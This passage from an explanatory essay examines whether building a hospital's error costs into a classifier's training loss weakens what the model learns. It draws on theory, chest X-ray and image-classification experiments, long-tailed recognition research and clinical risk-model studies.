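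Turner gives the example of rewarding a system for picking up trash. He argues that each reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as those that recognize trash, move toward it and put it away. He rejects the view that the system learns from the reward how good it is to have the trash put away. A system trained by strengthening computations need not care about reward, or even represent it. Turner concludes that we should not read a reward function as a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are.

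The argument applies at least as strongly to an X-ray classifier. Training at a weight of 0.99 changes the parameters so that certain patterns in an image raise the score. When a hospital later uses the network, nobody computes a loss, and the network cannot act to reduce one. It has no plan to save effort by examining the next image less closely.

*reward is the optimization target of capabilities*, a reply to Turner, agrees that his claims are true and important but limits them to what happens when someone runs a trained system. A participant in the discussion points out how much effort the developers of Dreamer, a reinforcement learning method, put into making it work well. So the people who design the training often pursue reward, even if the trained system doesn't. The designers of a classifier likewise choose its step sizes and stopping rule to get a low loss.

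Caplin and colleagues can accept all of this. They model the training procedure and claim only that its results change with the loss function as an agent's choices would. A network with no wants could still meet their conditions, just as a person's choices can fit a model of rational choice without the person doing any of its calculations. But an as-if model supports predictions only about the kinds of changes on which it has passed tests, here changes in the relative weight of two classes. It gives no reason to expect a network to respond to higher pay, resent a fine or hide what it has learned.

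### Tests on language models

Economists have also run consistency tests on language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers experiments in which models divide budgets, make consumer and moral choices, or solve problems that call for Bayesian updating. The models look rational in some narrow settings and fragile in others.

Many of these tests use the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which rules out choices that rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Caplin and colleagues describe the cost-based condition as the axiom's counterpart for learning. But they change the loss function and retrain the model, while the tests on language models usually change only the prompt. Consistent budget choices may therefore be weak evidence of how a model's training responded to incentives. To test the model for costly learning, a researcher would have to vary the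 value of a correct answer and record how often the model is right.

The survey recommends such tests for diagnosing a trained system but warns against taking a good result as evidence that the model has a stable utility function. Revealed preference theory assumes that one agent chooses from explicit budgets, whereas these experiments substitute a prompt for the budget and generated text for the purchases.

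## What does weighting the loss by human costs do to the reward for learning?

A designer who trains a classifier often knows that some errors matter more than others. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the designer usually trains the model with a penalty 99 times as large for errors on sick patients. Autor and colleagues call the assumption behind this practice the aligned learning premise. The premise is that training a model on the human's objective gives the best performance on that objective, because the objective then guides what the model learns. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), which multiplies each training example's loss by how bad an error on that example would be, similarly states that "aligning the training objective with the evaluation metric should improve performance".

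Autor and colleagues object that weighting the loss gives a classifier the right incentive for choosing a prediction but can weaken its incentive to learn to tell cases apart. Their November 2025 paper is under revision for the *Review of Economic Studies*, according to the CV of co-author Marx (2026).

Autor (2026), in *MIT 14.662 Spring 2026, Lecture 3*, compares the two tasks to a distinction that Chan, Gentzkow and Yu drew between human radiologists. A radiologist who worries more about missed cases will diagnose pneumonia more often, catching more cases but raising more false alarms. A more skilled radiologist can catch more cases without raising more false alarms. If radiologists differed only in how much they worried, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. Among 3,199 radiologists in the U.S. veterans' health system, those who diagnosed it more often also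 missed more cases, so they must have differed in skill. Designers weight the loss so that a classifier will miss fewer cases, even if it raises more false alarms, but Autor argues that the weights can also make the classifier less skilled.

The loss function matters for learning because models learn imperfectly. If a model could learn the true class of every image, the designer would only have to convert its answers into decisions.

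### Building the hospital's values into the loss

Let u(a, y) be the value to the hospital of making the call a when the true class is y, with no negative values. Let ℓ(p, a) be an ordinary proper loss, such as cross-entropy, for the prediction p when the true class is a. The utility-weighted loss is

ℓᵘ(p, y) = sum over all calls a of u(a, y) × ℓ(p, a).

If only a correct diagnosis has value, the weighted loss is the ordinary loss multiplied by the value of a correct diagnosis for that patient. The general formula also allows partial credit, for instance when a doctor mistakes one disease for another that needs the same treatment.

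Suppose the model has a posterior q, which gives each class y a probability q(y). The expected utility of a call is U(a), the sum over classes of q(y) × u(a, y). If we average the utility-weighted loss over the classes and collect the terms that belong to each call, we get

expected loss = sum over all calls a of U(a) × ℓ(p, a).

An ordinary expected loss has the same form, with probabilities in place of the U(a). Dividing every U(a) by their total makes them add up to one, as probabilities do, and doesn't change which prediction is best. Under a strictly proper loss, the best prediction is to report the probabilities, so here it must be

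pᵘ(a) = U(a) / (sum of U over all calls).

Autor and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that the best prediction under the utility-weighted loss is the expected utility of each call, scaled so that the values add up to one. The proof requires at least one call with positive value in every class, so that the total is never zero. The class with the highest prediction is also the call with the highest expected utility, so the designer can take the decision directly from the model's output.

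Suppose the hospital values treating a sick patient at 10, sending a healthy one home at 1, treating a healthy one at 0.8 and sending a sick one home at 0. If a patient has a 10 percent chance of pneumonia, the expected utility of treating him is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72, and the expected utility of sending him home is 0.9. The best prediction for pneumonia is 1.72 / (1.72 + 0.9), or 0.66, and the hospital treats him.

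Autor and colleagues note that adding a constant to every value leaves the human's preferences unchanged. However, it does change the reward for learning. Suppose that a right call is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and half of the patients have pneumonia. The careful reading, which moves the probability of pneumonia to 0.1 or 0.9, then removes 53 percent of the cross-entropy loss. If we add 1 to both values, the best predictions move only to 0.37 and 0.63, and the reading removes just 5 percent of the loss, although the hospital would make the same decisions. Telling someone to train a model on the human's objective is therefore not specific enough, because many loss functions express the same objective but reward learning very differently.

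### Separating what a model learned from what it predicts

A model trained on a utility-weighted loss doesn't output probabilities of disease, so the designer needs another way to see what it has learned. She can group the test patients by prediction and calculate Q, the share of each group that has pneumonia. If a model predicts 0.917 for 50 patients, of whom 5 are sick, and 0.999 for another 50, of whom 45 are sick, then Q is 0.1 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. This model has learned exactly as much as one that predicted 0.1 and 0.9 for the same groups.

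Within a group every patient has the same prediction, so the group's average loss depends only on that prediction and on the share of patients in each class. Averaging over the groups gives what Autor and colleagues call the learning identity:

average loss = average of (sum over classes y of Q(y) × ℓ(P, y)),

where P is the prediction. The identity splits training into two steps, finding an informative Q and then choosing a good prediction for each value of Q. The network need not work in two steps for the accounting to be correct. The test data do have to be plentiful, because in a small sample where every image got a slightly different prediction, each group would contain one patient and the model would seem to know everything.

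### The loss that remains after learning

Now suppose the model always makes the best prediction for its posterior. Let L(q) be the expected utility-weighted loss that remains at posterior q. For any fixed prediction, the expected loss is a straight line in q, and L(q) is the height of the lowest line at q. L is therefore the function G from the theory of scoring rules turned upside down. It is concave, bending only downward, and the reward for a test is

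L(prior) − (average of L over the posteriors).

Autor and colleagues also show in Proposition 2 that L has no kinks and that its gradient at q is the list of the best prediction's utility-weighted losses, one for each class. This is because, by Theorem 1, only one prediction is best at each q, so exactly one of the lines touches L there. The slopes of that line are its prediction's utility-weighted losses in each class.

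The paper infers the incentive to learn mainly from these slopes, but a slope can mislead because the reward for learning comes from the curvature of L, or how fast the slope changes. If L were a steep straight line, learning would bring no reward on average.

### One weight for each class

In the most common version, only correct calls have value, and a correct call in class y is worth w(y). With cross-entropy as the base loss, the penalty is −w(y) × log p(y), and Theorem 1 gives

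p(y) = w(y) q(y) / (sum over all classes of w × q).

The slope of L in the direction of class y is −w(y) × log p(y). Raising w(y) directly increases the slope, because mistakes on that class count for more. But it also raises the best prediction for the class, which reduces the slope by bringing the logarithm closer to zero.

For a patient with an even chance of pneumonia, the indirect effect is much larger. With weights of 1.98 for pneumonia and 0.02 for no pneumonia (a ratio of 99 to 1, with an average of one), the weight on pneumonia is almost double what it is under equal weights. But the best prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.99, so the size of its logarithm falls from 0.693 to 0.010. The product of the weight and the size of the logarithm is about 35 times smaller.

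If all the weight in the loss is on pneumonia cases, the best prediction is 1 for every patient, and using the image cannot reduce the loss. Similarly, a radiologist who receives a bonus for each confirmed case and no penalty for false alarms has no financial incentive to examine the image.

With two classes, we can also work out the curvature of L. If w₁ is the weight on pneumonia, w₂ the weight on no pneumonia and q the probability of pneumonia, it is

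w₁w₂ / ( q(1 − q) × (w₁q + w₂(1 − q)) ).

The table shows the best prediction and the reward for a test that moves beliefs only slightly, with weights again of 1.98 and 0.02, a ratio of 99 to 1. The reward is given as a multiple of the reward under equal weights.

| Probability of pneumonia | Best prediction | Relative reward for a weak test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 1.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
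| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.02 |

The prediction hardly changes over most of the range of probabilities, so learning the probability more exactly adds little reward. Below 1 percent, the prediction changes quickly and the weights increase the reward for learning.

A follow-up paper, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), proves that replacing a proper loss with a less curved one makes a model's calibrated predictions less spread out, under certain assumptions about how the model learns. It derives the same effect for building preferences into the loss, but adds that doing so can help with particular objectives when the assumptions fail. On the table's scale, weights of 99 to 1 make the loss less curved at some probabilities and more curved at others, so they don't reduce the reward for every test.

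### Two readings at 99 to 1

Suppose first that half of the patients have pneumonia and that the model can learn as much as the careful reading, with posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9. With weights of 99 and 1, the best prediction before learning is 0.99, and the expected loss is

0.5 × 99 × 0.01005 + 0.5 × 1 × 4.605 = 2.800.

At a posterior of 0.1, the best prediction is 0.917 and the expected loss is 3.098. At 0.9, the best prediction is 0.9989 and the expected loss is 0.779. The average expected loss is 1.939, so learning removes 0.861, or 31 percent of the loss at the prior, compared with 53 percent without weights.

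Now suppose that one patient in a hundred has pneumonia. Among 1,000 patients, a reading rules out pneumonia with certainty in 900. The other 100 include all 10 who are sick, so the posterior probability of pneumonia is 0 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. At the prior of 0.01, the best weighted prediction is 0.5, and the expected loss is (0.99 + 0.99) × 0.693 = 1.372. After the reading, the expected loss is zero for the 900 and 3.098 for each of the other 100, or 0.310 averaged over all 1,000. The reading removes 77 percent of the weighted loss but only 42 percent of the unweighted loss.

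| Share with pneumonia | Weights | Loss at the prior | Loss after learning | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Equal | 0.693 | 0.325 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 99 to 1 | 2.800 | 1.939 | 31% |
| 0.01 | Equal | 0.056 | 0.033 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 99 to 1 | 1.372 | 0.310 | 77% |

If we measure the reward for learning by the share of the loss that learning removes, the same weights reduce the reward when the disease is common and increase it when the disease is rare.

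The weights count each sick patient 99 times. A group of 50 sick and 50 healthy patients then counts as 4,950 sick and 50 healthy. The model can do well by predicting pneumonia for everyone, so it has less to gain from the images. A group of 10 sick and 990 healthy patients counts as 990 of each, and no single prediction does well for all of them. Autor and colleagues point out that the class-weight formula is the same as one that Saerens and coauthors derived in 2002 for adjusting predictions when class shares change. Designers who weight each class by the inverse of its frequency are in effect training on a population with classes of equal size.

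When a test moves beliefs only slightly, weights increase the share of the loss that learning removes if they bring the apparent share of sick patients closer to one half, and reduce it if they move that share further away. If pneumonia has w times the weight of no pneumonia, the effect reverses at a prior probability of pneumonia of 1 / (1 + √w). With weights of 99 to 1, learning removes a larger share of the loss when the prior is below about 9 percent and a smaller share when it is above.

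Pneumonia makes up 1.27 percent of the ChestX-ray14 collection, far below that threshold, and a weight of 99 raises its apparent share to 56 percent. By this measure, that weight should strengthen the incentive to learn when pneumonia is the only disease to detect. Yet weighted training did worse in Autor and colleagues' results, and they describe the effects in Caplin and colleagues' two-class experiment as small but consistent with this.

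Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighted training could conceivably give the best incentives where "initial learning is very easy", because the slope of L is higher with weights at extreme probabilities. A model that quickly became almost certain about most images would do the rest of its learning at such probabilities. In their illustration, where the weights add up to one, weighting makes the slope at the low end steeper only for probabilities below about 1 in 10,000. It increases the curvature over a much wider range, at every probability below 1 percent. If the disease is rare, the model starts in that range before it has learned anything.

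### More than two classes

When there are several diseases, weighting one heavily also affects the reward for telling the others apart. Suppose a third of X-rays show pneumonia, a third show an enlarged heart and a third show neither. A test can't detect pneumonia, but it rules out either an enlarged heart or a normal image. It leaves the probability of pneumonia at one third and moves the other two probabilities to two thirds and zero. This test removes 42 percent of the loss when the weights are equal, but only 12 percent when pneumonia has 99 times the weight of each other class.

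The hospital may not mind if it cares so little about an enlarged heart. But a network learns all its classes together, and features that help distinguish one disease may help with others. Autor and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the distortions grow in more complex problems with many classes.

### Why larger weights overall do not help

Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the shape of the loss. Doubling all the weights would not restore a weakened incentive, because the designer would have to shrink the training steps to match.

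For the same reason, the share of the loss that learning removes is a better measure of the incentive than the absolute amount. Suppose one patient in a hundred is sick and the weights add up to one. The reading removes 0.0106 of loss with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.0117 with equal weights of 0.5. The weighted incentive now looks slightly smaller, although only the units have changed. The gap is wider under the scaling in Autor and colleagues' experiments, which gives a model that always reports the prior the same loss with and without weights. The reading then removes about 0.013 with weights and 0.023 without. On that scale, the weights reduce the absolute reward even for this rare disease, although they increase the share of the loss removed.

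### The decision behind the loss

The hospital ultimately cares about making the right treatment decisions, not about cross-entropy. In the class-weighted case, it gains 99 for each sick patient it treats, 1 for each healthy patient it sends home, and nothing for a mistake. It should treat whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 1 percent, which is also when the weighted prediction is above 0.5. Raising the prediction from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore makes no difference to the hospital, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the decision, which increases the hospital's gain from 0 to 99 if the patient is sick.

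A designer cannot train directly on such a stepwise payoff by gradient descent. A slight change in the parameters usually changes no decision, so the payoff has a slope of zero, and gradient descent has no direction in which to adjust the parameters. Designers therefore train on a smooth loss in place of the payoff, which rewards every gain in accuracy, including gains that change no decision.

The next table shows the value of each reading described above to the hospital and under the two losses. Each value is a share of the improvement that a perfect reading would bring.

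| Measure | Half have pneumonia | One in 100 has pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's payoff | 0% | 91% |
| Loss with weights of 99 to 1 | 31% | 77% |
| Loss with equal weights | 53% | 42% |

When half of the patients have pneumonia, the reading is worthless to the hospital, which treats everyone either way. When one in a hundred has pneumonia, treating everyone and treating nobody both give a payoff of 0.99 per patient without the reading. The reading lets the hospital safely send home 900 of every 1,000 patients, which raises the payoff to 1.89, compared with 1.98 for a perfect reading.

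In both columns the weighted loss is closer to the hospital's own valuation. This supports the aligned learning premise, and it means that a weaker reward for learning need not be a fault. For the premise to fail, the weights must also discourage learning that the hospital could use. This might happen if a network has to learn useless distinctions before it can learn useful ones. A network that separates patients at 10 percent risk from those at 90 percent hasn't changed any of the hospital's decisions, but it may be on the way to finding patients whose risk is below 1 percent. An agent who could choose any test would choose the useful one immediately, but gradient descent has to learn in small steps, and a loss that is nearly flat along the way provides little guidance.

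Autor and colleagues define two tests of the premise. Both take a model trained without weights, convert its predictions with the formula of Theorem 1, and compare it with a model trained on the utility-weighted loss. If the converted predictions have the lower utility-weighted loss, weighting has failed by the measure used to train the weighted model. Autor and colleagues call this a failure of internal alignment. If the converted predictions lead to decisions with a higher payoff for the human, external alignment has failed too. They expect smaller differences on the second test, because two models can make quite different predictions about a patient and still lead to the same decision.

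## What happened when classifiers were trained with and without the human's costs?

Autor and colleagues compared weighted training and ex post weighting on chest X-rays and everyday photographs. For weighted training, they used a loss that, in most settings, gave one class 99 times the weight of each other class. For ex post weighting, they trained the network with ordinary cross-entropy and then applied the class-weight formula to its predictions. They scored both sets of predictions on test images by the weighted loss.

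### The design

For the X-rays, they used the 91,324 images in ChestX-ray14 that have a single label, either one disease or "no finding". They used 70 percent for training, 20 percent for testing and 10 percent to decide when to reduce the step size during training. The network was a 121-layer DenseNet already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. It had to tell all the diseases apart, whereas Caplin and colleagues' network only had to separate pneumonia from everything else. In four settings the extra weight went to one disease, and in a fifth each class had a weight inversely proportional to its frequency.

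The photographs came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections with ten and a hundred equally sized classes. Here the network was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and processes them together. It had 86 million parameters and had also been trained earlier on other photographs. The researchers put the extra weight on the class it did worst on, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100, because it classified the rest almost perfectly.

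They trained five networks for each condition and setting, scaled the weights to equalize the starting loss, and otherwise kept the usual training settings.

### Results in seven settings

The table shows averages over the five runs. Utility is the average value of the network's classifications, where a correct classification is worth the weight of its class and a wrong one is worth zero.

| Class with extra weight | Loss: weighted training | Loss: ex post weighting | Loss gain | Utility: weighted training | Utility: ex post weighting | Utility gain |
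|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (0.3% of X-rays) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 | 5.8% |
| Enlarged heart (1.2%) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0% |
| Collapsed lung (2.4%) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 | 2.3% |
| Infiltration (10.5%) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0% |
| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 | 0.130 | 4.0% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.1% |
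| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 | 0.9% |

Ex post weighting had the lower average loss in every setting. In all but infiltration (a hazy area in the lung), its worst run also beat the best run of weighted training. If the two methods were equally good, all five runs of ex post weighting would beat all five runs of weighted training only once in 252 times, so the randomness of training is unlikely to explain the pattern.

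The gains in utility are smaller and less consistent. For pneumonia, the worst run of ex post weighting matched the best run of weighted training. For an enlarged heart, the two methods had the same average utility, but weighted training did better when comparing their best runs and when comparing their worst runs. Autor and colleagues had expected smaller differences in utility because many improvements in the probabilities don't change the decision.

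Utility also depends on very few images. The shares that Autor and colleagues report imply that the test set contains only about 55 cases of pneumonia. At a weighting of 99 to 1, those 55 images carry roughly a quarter of the total weight of more than 18,000 images. Training more networks would not remove this noise, because it comes from the small number of sick patients.

The largest percentages in the loss column overstate the difference between the two methods for the photographs. In the cat setting, a program that learned nothing and gave every photograph the single best prediction would have a weighted loss of about 0.47. Weighted training removes 93 percent of that loss and ex post weighting removes 95 percent, so the 27 percent gain is a share of the small loss that weighted training left. In the maple tree setting, the two methods remove about 94 and 95 percent.

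Autor and colleagues measured the X-ray networks on the test images after each of 40 epochs and reported the lowest loss and the highest utility in each run. They did the same every 100 steps for the photographs. A hospital would have to pick a network before seeing the cases that matter, so the figures overstate how well both methods would do in practice. The loss and utility in one row may also come from different epochs. For pneumonia, at least, the choice of epoch doesn't explain the gap in loss, because ex post weighting had the lower loss at every epoch in every run.

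For pneumonia, they also scored a network trained without weights and left its predictions uncorrected. It did clearly worse than the network trained with weights, on both the weighted loss and utility. Training without weights therefore helps only if the designer applies the weights to the predictions afterward.

The gap is much smaller with two classes, about 0.4 percent of the weighted loss in Caplin and colleagues' pneumonia experiment. Autor and colleagues suggest that weighting does more harm on more complex problems. But the gap might also be small because Caplin and colleagues averaged the predictions of different networks for each image, which cancels many of a single network's errors, and because their lowest weight still favored pneumonia. The results on photographs don't clearly support the suggestion either, since the gap in loss is smaller with a hundred classes than with ten.

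### Features and the final layer

Six years earlier, *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019), from Facebook and the National University of Singapore, had found a similar pattern in a different problem. It studied collections in which a few classes have most of the images. The goal was high accuracy on a test set where every class is equally common. The usual remedy was to show the network each class equally often during training, which has the same average effect on the loss as weighting classes by the inverse of their frequency.

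Most layers of an image classifier turn the image into features, a list of numbers that describe it, and a final layer turns the features into a score for each class. Kang and colleagues asked which of these two parts the balancing helps. They trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet-LT, which has a thousand classes with between 5 and 1,280 images each. The table gives the network's accuracy, in percent, for classes with more than 100 training images, with 20 to 100, and with fewer than 20.

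| Images shown in training | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they occur | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Classes equally often | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Gradual change from the first to the second | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| As they occur, then classes equally often for the final layer only | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

Balancing throughout training did slightly better than no balancing, just as weighted training beat the uncorrected predictions for pneumonia. The best of these methods learned the features without balancing, then retrained only the final layer with balancing.

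Kang and colleagues also tested whether balanced training would improve the features. They took the network trained on images as they occur and retrained all of it on balanced data, which gave 46.3 percent accuracy, or 48.8 percent with smaller training steps. Retraining only the last block of layers and the final layer gave 48.9 percent. All three results were below the 49.5 percent they got when they left the features unchanged.

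Their method closest to ex post weighting involves no retraining. It shrinks the final layer's parameters for classes where they are large, mostly the common ones, by an amount chosen on separate data. The method reached 49.4 percent.

The result also held on iNaturalist 2018, which contains photographs of 8,142 species. Retraining the final layer gave 65.2 percent accuracy after 90 epochs, while the published figure for a loss with class weights was 61.1 percent. A rival method, LDAM-DRW, had a published score of 68.0 percent. Kang and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score and exceeded it only by training for 200 epochs. But LDAM-DRW also waits until a later stage of training to apply its class weights.

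Unlike Autor and colleagues, Kang and colleagues compared accuracy, so we don't know whether the balanced networks also did worse on the balanced loss they had trained on. Balanced sampling on ImageNet-LT also repeats each image from the rarest class 256 times as often as each image from the most common class.

### Retraining only the last layer

A later line of work applies the same division to misleading clues. Suppose most X-rays of collapsed lungs in a collection were taken after treatment and show a chest tube. A network may then learn to rely on the tube and miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed a remedy called deep feature reweighting. The designer trains the network as usual, then retrains only its final layer on a small set in which patients with and without a tube are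 equally common. The method assumes that ordinary training has already produced features for the disease itself, and that the final layer just gives too much weight to the features for the tube.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on realistic medical data. They found that it can raise accuracy for the group with the worst results, but that the retrained network remains susceptible to the misleading clues, so correcting the final layer is not always enough. This bears only indirectly on weighted training. If the method succeeded, that would show that ordinary training learns useful features, but not that weighted training learns worse ones.

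### Clinical risk models

Medical statisticians have studied the same practice in models that predict a patient's risk. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) trained such models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, to predict outcomes that occurred in 1.9 to 34.9 percent of cases. They trained each model once on the original data and once on each of three versions altered to make the two classes equal. The first version dropped patients from the larger class at random, the second duplicated patients from the smaller class, and the third used a method called SMOTE to create artificial patients by interpolating between real ones.

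The study's main measure of learning was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. With two classes, the class-weight formula never changes the order of the scores, so an ex post correction leaves the AUC the same. Balancing hardly changed the AUC either. The typical change was −0.002 with duplicated patients, −0.004 with dropped patients (not statistically significant) and −0.01 with SMOTE. Only one model clearly improved, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Its AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 when the larger class was cut, but it did worse on the study's other measures of accuracy.

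The predicted probabilities became much less accurate. The Brier score, the average squared error of a predicted probability, typically rose by 0.029 to 0.080. Most of this increase seems to come from the distortion that balancing necessarily causes. If 11.1 percent of patients have a disease and the designer makes the classes equal, the class-weight formula implies that the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of disease) will be too high by log(88.9 / 11.1), or 2.08. The next table compares this prediction with the overestimate that Andersen and colleagues measured after dropping patients.

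| Outcome and its frequency | AUC, original data | AUC, balanced data | Predicted overestimate | Measured overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, 4.0% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 3.18 | 3.42 |
| Death in intensive care within 48 hours, 4.6% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 3.03 | 3.16 |
| Coronary artery disease, 11.1% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 2.08 | 2.12 |
| Self-reported diabetes, 13.9% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 1.83 |

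In these four cases, a designer could remove nearly all of the overestimate with one subtraction. The formula fits less well for weekly low blood sugar in type 1 diabetes, where it predicts an overestimate of 2.24 and the measured one was about 1.0. Still, a higher Brier score is weak evidence that a balanced model learned less.

Andersen and colleagues used real patient data to check two earlier simulation studies. By their account, van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) simulated logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted measurements, and found that balancing made it overestimate the probability of rare outcomes without improving its ability to tell patients apart. Changing the decision threshold increased the number of detected cases by as much as balancing did. Carriero and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to several machine learning methods. They found that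 models trained without balancing were always at least as well calibrated as balanced ones, and that standard recalibration couldn't fully correct the balanced models. If that is right, balancing can harm a model beyond the predictable shift in its probabilities.

The clinical studies found no general benefit from balancing, but also little sign of the loss of learning that Autor and colleagues report. One possible reason is that most of these models start from measurements chosen by doctors, such as age and blood pressure, whereas an image network has to learn its own features. Another is that every outcome has only two classes, and Caplin and colleagues also found a small effect with two classes. The AUC could also miss a difference, because it gives all patients equal weight, while weights of 99 to 1 matter most for decisions about patients with a risk near 1 percent. The 2026 study altered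 the data instead of weighting the loss, so it isn't a replication of Autor and colleagues' experiment.

### How new is the finding?

Autor and colleagues write that, as far as they know, they are the first to show that putting costs into the training objective can hurt the human's goal because it hurts the machine's learning objective. They contrast this with earlier work by Elkan, who conjectured in 2001 that adding costs to training would make little difference, and by Vanderschueren and coauthors, who concluded in 2022 that using costs in the decision matters more than the stage at which they enter.

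The broader idea that weighting can damage what a network learns is older. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) traces the practice of learning features first and weighting later to LDAM-DRW, which came before Kang and colleagues' paper. By 2021 the idea was standard in research on rare classes. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) credits two earlier papers with showing that balancing or weighting throughout training harms feature learning. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) lists the advantage of unbalanced sampling for learning features as one of Kang and colleagues' two main observations. Autor and colleagues cite neither Kang and colleagues nor LDAM-DRW.

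Their claim is stronger if it refers to the measure they used to evaluate training. They judged weighted training by the same loss it was meant to minimize, and they corrected the unweighted predictions with a formula instead of further training. Caplin and colleagues, three of whom are also authors of the newer paper, had already made that comparison for two classes in 2022. The newer paper adds evidence of the failure with many classes, in single networks and by a wider margin.

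## Is a weaker incentive to learn the right explanation?

A classifier computes a score for each class, takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total to get probabilities. Ex post weighting multiplies a class's probability by a weight w and rescales, which is equivalent to adding log w to that class's score. With weights of 99 to 1, it adds 4.6 to the score for pneumonia and leaves the other scores unchanged. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) notes that such an adjustment moves the decision boundary without changing the features the network has learned.

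The final layer of a network normally adds an adjustable constant to each score. In weighted training, a network could therefore match ex post weighting exactly by learning the same features and raising one constant by 4.6. If the training program always found the lowest weighted loss and had unlimited data, weighted training could never do worse than ex post weighting. Yet it had the higher average loss in all seven of Autor and colleagues' settings. The gap must come from limited data, the way the training program searches, or when it stops.

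Too little training doesn't seem to be the problem. In the pneumonia setting, both methods had their lowest average loss on test images within the first ten of the 40 epochs. The loss was higher in later epochs, which suggests that the networks had begun to memorize their training images.

### The same choice in older statistics

Political scientists faced a similar choice with logistic regression. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) studies events such as wars, which can be thousands of times rarer than non-events. When data are expensive to collect, researchers may gather data on every year with a conflict but only a sample of the peaceful years, since extra peaceful years add little to the estimates. A model fitted to such a sample will overstate the risk of war.

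The online notes *Rare Events* describe King and Zeng's two corrections. Prior correction, which corresponds to ex post weighting, changes the model's intercept, the constant it adds to every case. If 1 percent of years have a conflict but half of the years in the sample do, prior correction subtracts log 99, or about 4.6, from the intercept. The other correction, which corresponds to weighted training, weights the observations when fitting the model.

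For a related kind of weighting, *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) finds that the weights only shift each group's log-odds if the sample is large and the logistic regression has the right form and no penalty on its parameters. When the sample is small, the better method depends on whether the model has the right form. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, cite Shimodaira's (2000) result that the unweighted estimate is best in large samples if the form is right. If the form is wrong, weights can help. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a straight line to a curve. The line can't match the whole curve, and the weights determine where it fits badly.

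A large network can fit almost any pattern, so it is closer to a model with the right form. Statistical theory therefore gives some reason, apart from incentives, to expect ex post weighting to perform better.

### Incentives along the path of training

In his February 2026 lecture, Autor attributes the machine's imperfect learning to "frictions" and argues that incentives matter because of them. He doesn't specify the frictions, but limited data and noisy training steps could both qualify, and a pseudo-cost could summarize either. To compete with other explanations, the incentive account has to predict where weighted training will do badly.

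One way to get a prediction is to look at the training steps. With two classes, the pull of a single image on the pneumonia score is

weight × (truth − prediction),

where the truth is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. Take weights of 1.98 and 0.02, and suppose that the network has so far learned only the best single prediction for everyone. If half of the patients are sick, that prediction is 0.99. The image of a sick patient then pulls with a strength of 1.98 × 0.01, or 0.02, compared with 0.5 under equal weights. The signal from which the network could learn features is 25 times weaker.

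If one patient in a hundred is sick, the best single prediction under the weights is 0.5, and a sick patient's image pulls with a strength of 1.98 × 0.5 = 0.99. Under equal weights the strength is the same, 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. So for a rare disease, the weights weaken the pull only later in training, among images that already look suspicious. Where the network puts the risk at 10 percent, a sick patient's image pulls with a strength of 0.17, compared with 0.9 under equal weights. Adam, which Autor and colleagues used for the X-rays, would cancel most of a uniform weakening but not one that affects some images more than others.

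Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, observed this path in a small experiment. They trained a network on 100 images of each of two handwritten digits and 10 images of each of two others. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare ones by step 150, and the rare ones from each other only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the weights change how fast the network learns each distinction but not the solution it eventually reaches.

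These results are for training images, and better progress on those may not carry over to new patients. Still, the results suggest that weights speed up early learning about rare classes, and the incentive explanation would be right only if the opposite were true for pneumonia.

### A few images carry most of the weight

Weighted training may also do worse because it relies heavily on a few images. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) credits to Kish (1965):

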